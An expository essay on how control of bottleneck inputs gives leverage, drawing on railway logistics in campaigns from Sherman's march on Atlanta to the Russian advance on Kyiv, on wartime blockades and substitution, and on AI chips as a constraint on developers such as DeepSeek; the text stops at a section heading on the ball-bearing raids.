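# Control of Bottleneck Inputs as Leverage in Military Campaigns and AI Development

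## What a bottleneck input is

A bottleneck input is one whose supply limits the output of a whole operation, however plentiful the other inputs are. Railway capacity has been one for armies, and specialised chips may now be one for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Whoever controls such an input can sometimes decide who advances and who stops, but control brings very little leverage when the user finds a replacement or when the holder would lose as much from a cut-off as the user.

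In the summer of 1941 Army Group Centre, one of three German army groups invading the Soviet Union, paused around Smolensk for more than a month and still could not gather enough supplies to advance on Moscow. *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (2017) attributes the shortage to the railways. Lorries could not support operations more than 300 to 400 km from a depot, so beyond that distance the armies depended on trains. Each army group was supposed to get 24 trains a day, but in late July only 30 or 40 a day reached all three groups combined, according to the diary of Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, cited in the CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*. Hitler also delayed the advance in August by sending part of the group south to fight at Kiev, against the wishes of most of his generals.

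DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with a well-regarded staff, raised about $7 billion in its first financing round in 2026 (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Yet its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the firm trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months because it lacked computing power, according to meeting minutes described by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The firm had the equivalent of about 20,000 high-end chips from Nvidia, the American designer, and most of them had arrived in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, but they are consistent with an older remark of his, quoted in Gulf News' *DeepSeek’s AI model tests limits of US restrictions on Nvidia chips*. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said, and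 he blamed the bans on shipping advanced chips instead. According to the minutes, however, he also conceded that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of the largest current size even if it spent all the new money on computing. The firm may therefore be short of both chips and funds, and Liang had some reason to emphasize the shortage of computing power because he was raising money to spend on it.

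### Telling a bottleneck from other inputs

An input is a binding constraint if adding a little more of it, while leaving everything else unchanged, would increase the operation's output.

Where an operation needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the test has a formula. Write q₁, q₂ and so on for the quantities available, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the quantities that one unit of output requires. Then

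output = the smallest of q₁/a₁, q₂/a₂, q₃/a₃, …

Suppose an attacking division needs one trainload of supplies a day and 400 working lorries. An army with six trainloads a day and 4,000 lorries can attack with only six divisions, even though it has enough lorries for ten, so trainloads are the bottleneck. A seventh daily trainload would let it attack with a seventh division, but another 400 lorries would not. Beyond ten trainloads a day, lorries become the bottleneck. An input is therefore a bottleneck only for a particular operation at a particular time and scale.

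Real operations fit the formula only loosely. The Allied armies that halted near the German border in September 1944 were short of more than petrol. *The Tyranny of Logistics*, part of the US Army's official history, reports that their tanks and trucks had crossed France without proper maintenance and that forward stocks of spare parts hardly existed, so more petrol alone would not have kept them moving for long, though many people believed it would. The proportions are not really fixed either. The supply organisation had kept the advance going for a while by immobilising newly arrived divisions and using their men and vehicles as truck companies. This is substitution, which means meeting the same need with another input, another method or less of the scarce input. It is also good evidence of where the limit lay, since an army would idle fresh divisions to gain trucks only if it valued the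 trucks more.

An input is a bottleneck when having more of it would allow more progress, though people often use the word for any important input. An army would collapse within days without drinking water, but in a country full of rivers, more water would not help it advance any further.

An input's cost is also a poor guide to whether it is a bottleneck. AI developers spend heavily on computing. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites press reports that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, spends nearly ten times as much on computing as on salaries. But OpenAI could spend just as much if chips were on open sale in any quantity, and the limit would then be its budget. A cheap input can also be the bottleneck. In the first Russian winter, German locomotives broke down in large numbers partly because there were too few covered sheds to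 keep them in. A rising price is somewhat better evidence, because buyers bid up what they cannot get enough of. The essay adds that a leading Nvidia processor now costs three times what one did five years ago, after inflation, but part of the increase pays for a better product, since the newer processor does far more arithmetic.

The last confusion is between a bottleneck and concentration, the degree to which few suppliers or countries provide an input. If one company made every zip fastener in the world and had warehouses full of them, its customers would have a single supplier but no shortage. Concentration matters a good deal once an input binds, because a user refused by one supplier has few others to ask, but concentration alone doesn't mean that the input binds.

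### Deliveries and stocks

When the Allies halted in 1944, they had a large stock of supplies on the Continent but a small throughput, which is the amount that can reach the user, or pass through a process, per unit of time. Most of what they had landed was still in Normandy, at the far end of supply lines 450 miles long, and rail repair could not keep up with the armies. Stiffening German resistance also helped to stop them. For an army supplied by rail, the critical place is the railhead, where supplies leave the train and continue by road. Goods behind the railhead are of little use to the army until a train brings them up, and they then need lorries to reach the troops.

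Stock and throughput together decide how long an operation can keep going. Suppose an army uses 12,000 tonnes a day while attacking and 6,000 while resting, and trains bring 9,000. Each day of attack draws 3,000 tonnes from the depots. If the depots start with 30,000, the army can attack for ten days and must then rest for ten to refill them. An observer would see the army advance, stop and advance again, but would never see it run out of supplies. Something like this happened in 1941. The CIA concludes from a wartime American estimate and Halder's notes that the quiet intervals at the front reflected the time needed to build up stocks for the next push.

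Unlike fuel and shells, which are consumed in use, chips are a stock that provides a throughput of computation for years. A laboratory whose deliveries stop keeps the chips it already has but cannot add more, which hurts most if its rivals are growing fast.

### What the chips do

AI development requires three technical inputs (data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute") and people to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes compute as the engine and data as the material it processes.

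This work produces a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training means finding good values for them. To train a language model, the computer takes a passage of text, uses the current weights to predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across an immense body of text. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance on human judgements of its answers. Inference means running the finished model. The computer takes a question and calculates an answer without changing the weights. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service runs many copies of the model all day.

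Training models and serving users require much the same kind of chip, though the installations can look different from outside. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that computers serving users need constant internet traffic, while those used for training mostly read data stored on site. Laboratories also use chips to test research ideas and generate artificial training data. A developer with too few chips therefore has to choose how much of their time to give to serving customers, running experiments and training a larger model.

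An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI. Nearly all the arithmetic in a modern model consists of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and most of these calculations can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor runs a few streams of instructions quickly, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Graphics processors already had this design because they calculate the colours of many pixels at once, and their use for training AI systems around 2010 to 2012 began the current era of AI.

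The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do per second, and the size of a training run is the total:

total operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

For illustration, ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieving 40 per cent of that, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Thirty thousand such chips would take a little over three months, provided that their connections are fast enough for them all to work on one job. A laboratory with fewer chips can, in principle, reach the same total by waiting longer, but its model may be out of date by the time it is finished.

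Several companies handle a chip before it does any of this. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia design the circuit with specialised software. A fabrication plant builds it on discs of silicon, using lithography machines that print the pattern with light. Cloud companies or AI developers then install thousands of the chips in a data centre, a building with the power, cooling and internal network to run them together. They use the chips themselves or rent them out. At several of these steps, very few companies in the world can do the work.

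### Four conditions for leverage

Denial means withholding an input to weaken its user. In 1941, for example, Soviet railwaymen drove their locomotives east and wrecked the engine depots they left behind. Leverage is the broader ability to change what another actor does or can do by withholding an input, threatening to withhold it, or setting terms for access.

Control of an input gives leverage only under four conditions:

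1. The input binds: what the user has left after the holder withholds its share is too little to keep output up.
2. The user cannot replace it in time.
3. The holder can actually keep it from the user.
4. The user's loss brings the holder something worth more than the cost of withholding.

The list overlaps with the one in IAPS's essay, which calls compute strategic because it is scarce, controllable, concentrated and highly useful. The essay argues that more efficient algorithms have not made compute less valuable, but it does not list difficulty of replacement as a separate property. It also does not cover how much withholding an input would harm its owner. An input could therefore have all four properties and still give its owner little leverage.

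Each condition can fail while the other three hold. Suppose a cannery's output depends on how many fish its boats bring in. Its only supplier of tin, who owns a rival cannery and wants this one to close, refuses to sell for a season. The cannery has two seasons' worth of tin in storage, so it packs as many fish as before, and the catch still limits its output.

Whether a buyer can replace an input in time depends on how soon the substitute arrives as much as on the technology. Suppose a bus company buys all its diesel from the one refinery nearby, and the refinery's owner, who is starting his own bus line, stops deliveries for good. The company has enough fuel for 20 days. If road tankers from the next province can begin regular deliveries in 12 days, the company pays somewhat more for diesel but its buses keep running. If the tankers need 40 days, the buses stop for 20.

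Some inputs are hard to withhold. A seed merchant might breed a wheat that doubles the harvest on poor soil, where no other crop grows as well, and refuse to sell it to one valley to favour his own farms. The valley's farmers could still get a sack from cousins across the hill, sow it and keep part of the crop for next year's seed. Computer code is also hard to withhold, because copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Sastry and colleagues emphasise the contrast with chips, which are physical objects that a seller can deliver to one buyer and refuse to another. They use the term excludability for the ability of a supplier or government to keep a particular user from an input.

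The fourth failure is the easiest to overlook because cutting off the input would harm the buyer. For example, a mine might sell all its ore to one smelter, whose furnaces can take no other ore. If the mine's owner stopped deliveries, the smelter would go cold within a week. But the mine would immediately lose all its income and still have wages to pay on Friday, and the smelter has nothing the owner wants except the money it already pays him.

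## How rail capacity limits the reach of armies

Armies supplied by rail are a good test of the first condition, that the input binds. Staff officers counted trains and tons every day, so historians can often compare what an army needed with what arrived.

### What one more train is worth

With only two inputs, the formula for fixed proportions becomes shorter. Write X and Y for the quantities available, and a and b for the output that one unit of each allows. Then

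output = min(aX, bY)

where min means the smaller of the two. Economists call the output gained from one more unit of an input its shadow price. While aX is smaller than bY, the first input has a shadow price of a and the second has a shadow price of zero.

Suppose a gang of labourers at a railhead can unload two trains a day, and each locomotive can bring up one. With three gangs and ten locomotives, the army receives min(2 × 3, 1 × 10) = 6 trainloads a day. The shadow price of a gang is two trainloads a day, and that of a locomotive is zero. An eleventh locomotive might do harm, because its train would stand full on a track that other trains need. Five gangs could unload all ten trains, and the army would then need more gangs and more locomotives to receive an eleventh trainload.

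A railway line's capacity depends on several inputs. *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* explains that in the steam age a locomotive worked only the 80 km or so between its own depot and the next, so trains changed engines along the way. Running one more train a day over a long line therefore required an extra locomotive at every depot. Signals divided the track into blocks that could each hold only one train at a time, so the number of blocks and passing places also limited traffic. Lines that army engineers had restored usually carried 12 trains a day in each direction on single track and 24 on double track, while double-track lines in Germany might carry 72 or even 144. A German military train carried 450 tonnes of cargo, so 12 trains a day could deliver 5,400 tonnes.

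Railways could get more out of a line by changing how they ran their trains, as well as by improving equipment. Soviet railways had primitive signals, but they ran almost all their trains at the same low speed, about 25 km an hour, so fast trains never held up slow ones. In 1930 they carried more freight per kilometre of track than American railways did.

### Sherman's railway to Atlanta

In May 1864 William T. Sherman, a Union general in the American Civil War, set out from Chattanooga, Tennessee, to take the Confederate city of Atlanta. Supplies for his army of about 100,000 men and 35,000 animals came over a single-track railway from Louisville, Kentucky, 473 miles from Atlanta. In *Memoirs of General William T. Sherman*, he calls supply the great question of the campaign.

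A month earlier, the line from Nashville to Chattanooga could barely meet the daily needs of the troops already at the front. Sherman first cut demand on the line. He banned civilian traffic, stopped the army from issuing food to local people, and made reinforcements and beef cattle travel on foot. President Lincoln asked him to relent for the sake of poor Unionists in East Tennessee, but Sherman replied that the railway could not provide for both the army and the people. His order roughly doubled the stores accumulating at the front each day, but this was still not enough.

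Sherman then asked his head of transport, Colonel Anderson, to deliver 130 cars a day, each carrying ten tons. Anderson had about 60 working locomotives and 600 cars, and said he needed 100 locomotives and 1,000 cars. Sherman told him to keep every train that arrived from Louisville. The president of the Louisville railway protested, then agreed to do the same with trains coming from the North. Months later Sherman saw cars in Georgia bearing the names of almost every railway north of the Ohio River. He credited his success to this improvisation as much as to any other single fact. The track could carry far more once it had enough trains, so the scarce input in April 1864 was rolling stock.

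During the campaign, 16 trains of ten cars ran forward each day, carrying 1,600 tons in all. Sherman worked out what the same deliveries would have required by road. A wagon with six mules could haul two tons for 20 miles a day, so 800 wagons would have had to arrive every day. His total implies that each wagon needed 46 days for the round trip, close to the 47 that 473 miles each way would take:

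800 × 46 = 36,800 wagons

Every day, 800 wagons would have passed any point on the road in each direction, or more than one a minute during twelve hours of daylight. Sherman thought this impossible on the region's roads.

His total is larger than the army strictly needed. Elsewhere in the memoirs he allows about three pounds of food a day for a soldier and 20 pounds for a horse or mule. By that measure his men needed 150 tons and his animals 350, less than a third of what the trains could carry, although the army also had to have ammunition and clothing. About 11,500 wagons could have hauled 500 tons a day. But wagons would have failed even on this smaller scale, because of what the mules ate. On a 46-day trip one team would need

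6 mules × 20 pounds × 46 days = 5,520 pounds

and its wagon held only 4,000. The team would have eaten the entire load and more, so adding wagons would not have helped. On the same ration, a team sent about 330 miles from its base would use up its load on the way there and back and deliver nothing. Kelley (2022), in *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*, gives a similar limit of about 300 miles for an army wagon.

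Sherman planned to bring forward only five pounds of grain a day for each animal and no hay, because he expected the animals to graze on grass and cornfields in Georgia. On that ration, a team would eat 1,380 pounds of its 4,000-pound load during the trip and could deliver the other 2,620. But tens of thousands of mules using a single road would soon have eaten the grass beside it.

Even the railway sometimes had little capacity to spare. Near Kenesaw Mountain, the trains were so full of ammunition, food and forage that they could not bring enough potatoes and cabbage, and scurvy spread until the blackberries ripened. Sherman recalls his skirmishers fighting a sizable battle, without orders, for old fields full of blackberries.

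### The Prussian railways in 1870

In July 1870 Prussia and its German allies moved 380,000 men to the French border in 19 days. The Prussian general staff had rehearsed the movement since 1867, when it took 32 days. But Kelley points out that the rehearsals covered only the troops, not their food. The supply units travelled on the last trains, so the first men to arrive had only the food they carried or could buy or requisition nearby.

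The supply wagons then had to follow the armies by poor side roads, with few workshops to repair them. One of the three armies began with 2,000 wagons and had 20 left by the middle of October. At home, contractors kept loading trains whether or not anyone could receive them. Full trains stood on the lines from the frontier back to Cologne and Frankfurt because the army lacked labourers to unload them and transport beyond the railheads. At one point 2,322 cars held 16,000 tons of supplies for a single army. More trains would only have lengthened the queue, which was already causing a shortage of cars on railways all over Prussia.

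Yet within weeks the Germans had surrounded one French army at Metz and captured another, along with Emperor Napoleon III, at Sedan. They needed almost no railway supply because many of the battles took place within 40 miles of the border and the crops had been harvested. The country between Metz and the Loing, a river south of Paris, held about 100,000 tons of flour and as much fodder, and the army that marched through it consumed only 6,500 tons. The infantry fired an average of 56 cartridges a man in the whole war, slightly fewer than each man carried.

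The siege of Paris was much harder to supply. A moving army reaches new fields every day, but 200,000 men now had to stay in one district, which the French had stripped of crops and livestock. The fortress of Toul blocked the railway until 25 September, and the French had destroyed bridges and tunnels further along. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, had to send thousands of soldiers to bring in the harvest, and much of the army spent two months collecting and processing food. The line to Paris opened on 22 November. The heavy guns that Moltke had ordered forward on 9 September opened fire on the city on 5 January.

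Kelley argues that a single railway line could have supplied the Germans besieging Paris. His estimate that the whole invasion force consumed only 100 tons a day must be far too low, since at Sherman's ration the men around Paris would have eaten 300 tons a day, not counting their horses' feed. But Sherman's single track carried more than five times those 300 tons, so Kelley is probably right about the line. The Germans could hardly stay around Paris in October without a working railway, although they had been able to advance without one in August.

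### How far armies could live off the land

In *Supplying War* (1977), the historian Martin van Creveld argued from campaigns like this one that from the Thirty Years War until 1914, armies drew most of their supplies from the country they marched through, even after railways existed. By 1914 this was no longer possible. According to Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld’s “Supplying War”*, armies had grown much larger relative to the population around them, and they consumed things that farms could not provide. The Germans who invaded France in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941 still took most of their food locally, but they could not forage for enough fuel, spare parts or shells. In 1870, according to van Creveld, ammunition had made up less than 1 per cent of an army's supplies.

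Van Creveld's best-known critic, John Lynn, objects that the book leaves out naval warfare and the American experience, which probably distorts its conclusions. Sherman's 1864 campaign is an obvious difficulty for the book, since it already depended on a railway to a degree that van Creveld associates with 1914. Lynn also considers "living off the land" too crude a term for methods that ranged from plunder to orderly purchase. He argues that armies had to draw bread from magazines, or supply depots, because villages had too few ovens to bake for them.

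A review for the fortieth anniversary of *Supplying War* finds fault with both historians. Armies carried their own field ovens, so baking close to the troops does not mean that the flour came from a distant magazine. The review also corrects Lynn's emphasis on fodder, which made up most of an old army's supplies by weight. An army might need 225,000 pounds of food and 800,000 pounds of fodder a day. If the food comes from a magazine 50 miles away and the fodder from fields within five miles, hauling the food takes about 11 million pound-miles and hauling the fodder takes 4 million. Food then accounts for nearly three-quarters of the transport, though it is less than a quarter of the weight. An army short of transport therefore has to consider how far each ton must travel as well as how many tons it needs.

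Much of this dispute concerns the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. It has less bearing on armies with tanks and heavy guns, which may find food in captured villages but are unlikely to find enough shells there.

### Capacity gained and lost during a war

Russia fought Japan in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905 at the far end of the Trans-Siberian Railway, thousands of kilometres from most of its people and industry. The line had a single track and, when the war began, a gap at Lake Baikal. Ships ferried men and supplies across the lake, and in the first winter engineers laid rails over the ice. During 1904 Russia completed the railway around the southern shore and added passing places elsewhere so more trains could run each day. Reinforcements arrived faster, and by the summer of 1905 the Russian army in Manchuria was larger than ever. But by then the army had lost the battle of Mukden, the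 navy had lost most of its ships, and revolution had broken out at home. Russia made peace that September, before its larger army had fought another major battle.

The Germans raised their railway capacity before they invaded the Soviet Union. In early 1940, their eastern lines could carry 198 trains a day in each direction. The state railway used 30,000 workers and 300,000 tonnes of steel to double that figure at the Soviet border, according to *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945*. It could not raise capacity beyond the border until the army had captured the lines there.

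Soviet rails were also further apart than German ones, and van Creveld considered this difference in gauge the main cause of the German supply problems from August 1941. Davie (2024) disagrees in *A Response to ‘Russia’s Iron Horse and its Logistic Limitation’*. He writes that by August the Germans had converted 16,000 km of track and were unloading trains at Orsha, in eastern Belarus. Railways can change gauge quickly; in 1886 those in the southern United States altered 18,500 km of track in 36 hours. Davie attributes the supply problems to signals and locomotive depots that the Germans had not repaired, and to a campaign that lasted much longer than they expected.

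Inexperience made matters worse. The directorate that was to run the railways behind Army Group Centre began work at Brest with 60 men and no telephones, timetables or route maps. It had to send locomotives out for days at a time to find out where the lines went. The Germans controlled the railways long before they could get enough trains through.

Fedor von Bock, who commanded the army group, needed 30 trains a day to build up stocks for the attack on Moscow and received 18 at best, according to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR’s railway system*. At 450 tonnes a train, that was at most 8,100 tonnes a day instead of 13,500. This 40 per cent shortfall could have had a disproportionate effect on his plans, because only supplies that his waiting troops didn't use could go into stock. Suppose, for illustration, that the troops used 15 trainloads a day. Thirty trains would then have added 15 trainloads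 a day to the stocks, and 18 trains only three, so preparing the same attack would have taken five times as long.

Exact figures for German supply in 1941 deserve some caution. According to the CIA, the American analysts who tried to estimate German supply during the war had so little information that they reconstructed German troop strength division by division from the *New York Times*.

### Advancing beyond the reach of supply

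The Red Army could advance further than it could keep its troops supplied. It had few lorries, so it planned each offensive to be short, as Davie describes. An army that relied mostly on horses would advance for about ten days and 150 km, and a tank army might go 300 km. Before the attack, trains spent about ten days bringing supplies to a base 60 to 90 km behind the front. Supply lorries then carried them to dumps near the guns, with help from the fighting units' own vehicles. The troops fired most of their ammunition in the opening bombardment and the first days of fighting, when it had to be carried only a short distance. They then loaded what they could onto their vehicles and set off in pursuit, largely cut off from their base until engineers restored a railway behind them.

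Neighbouring groups of Soviet armies took turns attacking while the others built up supplies. The overall advance therefore continued even though no single group advanced continuously, and only one group in each sector needed large deliveries at any time.

In January 1945 the 8th Guards Army advanced 450 km from the Vistula to the Oder, three times the usual distance. It had about 4,000 motor vehicles for 80,000 men, while a British infantry division had as many for 15,000. The speed of the advance helped to solve the supply problem, because the Germans had no time to remove their food depots or destroy the railways. The Soviet troops captured a railway line beyond the Vistula along with its trains, and engineers repaired the railway bridge in eight days instead of the expected 18. If the Germans had emptied the depots and destroyed the line, the army would probably have had to stop much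 earlier.

### The advance on Kyiv

In November 2021, with Russian troops gathering near Ukraine, the American officer Alex Vershinin estimated how far the Russian army could go from its railways, in War on the Rocks' *Feeding the Bear* (2021). He assumed that a truck drives at 45 miles an hour, takes an hour to load and another to unload, and works about 12 hours a day. For a distance of d miles, each round trip takes

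2 + 2d/45 hours

At 45 miles this is four hours, so the truck makes three trips a day. At 90 miles it makes two, and at 180 miles one. Trucks that can only just supply an army 45 miles from its dumps will therefore deliver a third less at 90 miles and two-thirds less at 180.

Vershinin concluded that the Russian army could not meet its needs more than 90 miles (about 145 km) beyond its supply dumps. Replacing a single volley from a Russian army's rocket launchers would take 56 to 90 truckloads, and the army's supply brigade had only 150 general cargo trucks. To advance farther, the army would have to pause to set up new dumps and railheads, which could take from a few days to a couple of weeks.

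The 90-mile limit is approximate. His calculation assumes that drivers work 12 hours a day, which is just enough time for two trips at that distance. If they could work 14 hours, they could make two trips a day at up to 112 miles, though bad roads would reduce that distance.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and abandoned its advance on Kyiv about five weeks later. During the advance, the historian Phillips O'Brien noticed that only one Russian thrust, from Sumy towards Kyiv, had gone well beyond 140 km, according to The Bulwark's *Russia's Logistical Nightmare Will Keep Getting Worse*. This fits Vershinin's estimate, but determined defence could also explain it. The main column from Belarus barely tested the estimate because the border is only about 100 km from Kyiv in a straight line, although the roads are longer and the supply dumps were further back.

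Ukraine has the same broad-gauge tracks as Russia, so the gauge was not a problem this time. But the Ukrainians held the railway junctions at Chernihiv and Sumy, so the Russians could not simply run supply trains through to Kyiv behind their troops.

Davie explains the shortages differently. In his account, the troops heading for Kyiv carried only three days' supplies because their commanders expected them to drive into the city as an occupation force and, presumably, draw supplies there. When that failed, the army sent a long convoy forward as a mobile depot. If he is right, the shortage began with a bad plan, and more trucks would have prevented it only if the commanders had also decided to load them. Davie adds that calculating Russian capacity by Western methods is risky, because Soviet armies had often used their fighting units' vehicles to carry supplies. His account of the plan is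 partly conjecture, but it fits how little the troops carried.

Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Modern War Institute's *Russia’s Logistical Problems May Slow Down Russia’s Advance* attributed some delays to supply problems and others to Ukrainian resistance, especially around Kharkiv. The article, which also reassessed its author's earlier estimates, described poor supply as unlikely to be fatal to the invasion. The advance around Kyiv failed within weeks, but this does not prove that supply was the cause.

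### Attacking a railway

Railways are hard to keep closed because broken track can be repaired quickly. Sherman thought one man could break or move a rail on his line in a minute, but his trains usually carried tools and materials for such repairs, and he kept his guards for the bridges and trestles, which took much longer to rebuild. On one night in August 1943, Soviet partisans broke German railway lines in ten thousand places, but repair crews soon had the trains running again. Davie concludes that closing a railway means destroying bridges, which are usually well defended, or very long stretches of track. An attacker can reduce capacity by hitting signalling centres, but even a basic service still delivers a great deal. The Allied bombing of German railways in 1944 and 1945 did far more lasting damage, but on a much larger scale.

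In 2025 Russian drones hit Ukrainian locomotives, depots and stations, while Ukrainian drones hit fuel trains and the substations that power electric lines in Russia. These are more sensible targets than plain track, since a crew can replace a rail within hours but cannot build a locomotive. But the number of strikes is a poor measure of how much less the railways carry. Measuring that would require daily train counts from before and after the strikes, which neither government has much reason to publish during a war.

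### Resistance and command

Many historians would say that enemies and generals decide campaigns, and that railways explain much less than these examples suggest. Soviet soldiers fought on in 1941 when the Germans expected them to collapse, and Hitler sent part of Army Group Centre south. Ukrainians defended Kyiv when Russian commanders apparently expected little resistance. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Feeding Victory* (2020) quotes Dwight Eisenhower's remark that logistics "controls all campaigns and limits many". The claim that logistics limits many campaigns is easier to defend than the claim that it controls all of them.

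Rail capacity limits commanders' options but still leaves them choices. In August 1941 the Germans could not supply an immediate attack on Moscow by the whole army group, but Hitler could still choose between waiting to build up stocks and using part of the force elsewhere. Bork, a former German transport officer, goes somewhat further in *Comments on Russian Railroads and Highways*, where he treats the capacity of roads and railways as decisive for the speed and radius of land operations. Even on his view, the commander still chooses the direction of the attack and can choose badly.

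Resistance also changes how much an army needs. During the battles for Grozny, in Chechnya, Russian guns fired up to 4,000 shells a day, or about 50 truckloads by Vershinin's count. In Georgia in 2008, some Russian units used up their entire basic load of ammunition in 12 hours. The Prussian infantry of 1870, by contrast, hardly needed any replacement cartridges. In the formula, stronger resistance lowers a, the progress that each trainload allows. An army that can spare 1,000 tonnes a day for an advance can cover 20 km a day if it uses 50 tonnes per kilometre. If stronger resistance raises consumption to 200 tonnes per kilometre, it can cover only 5 km a day with the same number of trains.

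## When a lost input can be replaced

An army short of trains can make its reinforcements walk and graze its horses on local grass. An economy has many more ways to cope with a shortage, since it has more people, more machines and more uses for each material. In both world wars, governments tried to cripple an enemy by cutting off something that looked indispensable, and the results usually disappointed them. They had often picked an input the enemy needed, but underestimated how much of it the enemy could replace or do without.

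### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which users cut their use of an input, relative to the others, when its relative price rises by 1 per cent. At σ = 0, they must use the inputs in fixed proportions, like the trains and unloading gangs at a railhead.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites a US Department of Energy estimate that manufacturers of certain magnets would cut their use of heavy rare earths, a group of scarce metals, by about 43 per cent if the price of these metals doubled. If nothing else in the magnets changed, that would imply an elasticity of roughly 0.8.

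A standard formula, the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), turns σ into a loss of output. Let X be the quantity of the threatened input and Z the quantity of everything else, and set both at 1 before the cut. Then

output = [a × X^r + (1 − a) × Z^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where ^ means "to the power of". The weight a is the input's share of total cost before the cut, provided that each input earns what it adds to output. At σ = 0 the formula becomes the smaller of X and Z, and at σ = 1 it becomes X^a × Z^(1 − a).

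Take an input with a weight of 0.1 and halve it. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, and 0.5 to the power of −1 is 2. Output falls to

1/(0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 1/1.1 = 0.91

or by about 9 per cent. The same calculation for other elasticities, and for a nearly total loss, gives these results:

| σ | Fall in output if half the input is lost | Fall in output if 99% of the input is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
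| 0.1 | 36% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 7% | 37% |

Users give up the least valuable uses of an input first, so a little flexibility helps them a great deal when half the supply remains but hardly at all when almost none does. An attacker who destroys half the supply therefore does much less than half the damage of a complete cut-off.

In real economies, σ varies with the depth of the shortage and rises with time. A factory that loses a material still has the same machines and designs the next day, but it can draw on its stocks and waste less. Within weeks it can reserve what is left for its most important products, and within months its engineers can redesign some of the others. New sources of supply usually take longest. According to Akimitsu, building a mine takes four to five years, even where the deposit is already known. The worst time for the user is often after the stocks have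 run out and before the new supply arrives.

### Essential uses

In the early 1960s, the American economist Mançur Olson attributed the disappointing results of economic warfare to substitution. According to a column on VoxEU, he thought no good should be called essential, not even food. He wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". People need grain for bread, but they also use it for beer, cake and pig feed, so a country that loses a tenth of its grain can keep making bread by brewing less beer.

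Olson argued that in a well-integrated economy, another dollar's worth of food adds about as much to a country's strength as another dollar's worth of anything else. If it added more, people would already have moved land and labour into farming until it no longer did. This holds only for small changes, since a country that lost all its food could not make up for it with an equal value of cloth.

Olson also criticised how Allied economists had chosen bombing targets. They worked in the tradition of Wassily Leontief, who had drawn up tables of how much each industry buys from every other. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2024) describes how American planners used this approach to look for goods that many war industries needed, above all ball bearings and synthetic oil. The tables had fixed coefficients, so if a lorry took 40 bearings, halving the supply of bearings would halve the number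 of lorries. Olson objected that such a model makes the loss of any "essential" commodity look crippling because it rules out substitution from the start.

The planners' assumption was reasonable over a very short period, because a half-built gearbox designed for ball bearings does need them. But a missing component takes time to stop an army, and by then the factory may have switched to a design that doesn't need ball bearings.

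Olson accepted that substitution had limits. He expected an attack on supplies to fail mainly when the target had a rich economy, with many inessential uses to give up, and lost only part of its supply.

### Food under blockade

Before the First World War, British farms supplied about 35 per cent of the country's food and German farms about 80 per cent. *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) examines why Britain nevertheless had enough food while Germany went short.

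In February 1917 German submarines began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. The navy thought that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain out of the war within six months, and in April it sank more than 850,000 tons. Convoys then made the sea much safer, and more than 99 per cent of the 16,693 ships that sailed in them between May 1917 and November 1918 escaped harm. American shipyards also replaced many of the lost ships. These measures protected the supply rather than substituting for it, but they did not restore it fully. British imports fell from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917.

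The country coped by changing what its ships carried. Firms and the government put off building houses and factories, which reduced imports of timber and iron and left more room on ships for wheat. Importers bought more from North America and less from Australia, which shortened voyages. Millers turned more of each grain into flour, and the government restricted brewing. Farmers ploughed up pasture, because an acre of wheat or potatoes yields more calories than an acre of grazing. Even in the worst years, average consumption stayed above 3,300 calories a day for each "man", a standard unit that allows for the smaller needs of children and less active adults.

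Broadberry and Vonyó attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in Germany's food consumption to the blockade. Most of the rest came from a collapse in farm output, because the government had mobilised too much of the economy for war. Harrison (2020) points out in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* that Germany had also gone to war with its main foreign suppliers of food, so it would have lost much of this trade even without a blockade. It could still import some food through neutral neighbours.

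The contrast reflects more than substitution, because Britain had a strong navy and an American supplier that was also willing to lend, and Germany had neither. But it still shows how poorly the peacetime figures of 35 and 80 per cent worked as predictors. They recorded where each country's food came from before the war, and gave no indication of how much German farms would produce once the army had taken what it wanted.

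When the Second World War began, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942, according to Harrison and Voth, food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first months, and British farms had made up only part of the difference. Yet the calories eaten per person hardly changed. People ate more bread and potatoes, which the government did not ration during the war, and less sugar, fruit and fish. Olson estimated that changes in diet and farming saved 50 million tons of shipping space over the whole war, equal to nearly two years of normal imports other than oil.

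Feeding the country in this way required far more tractors and left civilians short of clothing, fuel and household goods. Some poorer countries that had grown nearly all their own food before the war struggled to feed their people, because they had few luxuries to give up or because their markets were too fragmented to move food to where people needed it.

### The ball-bearing raids

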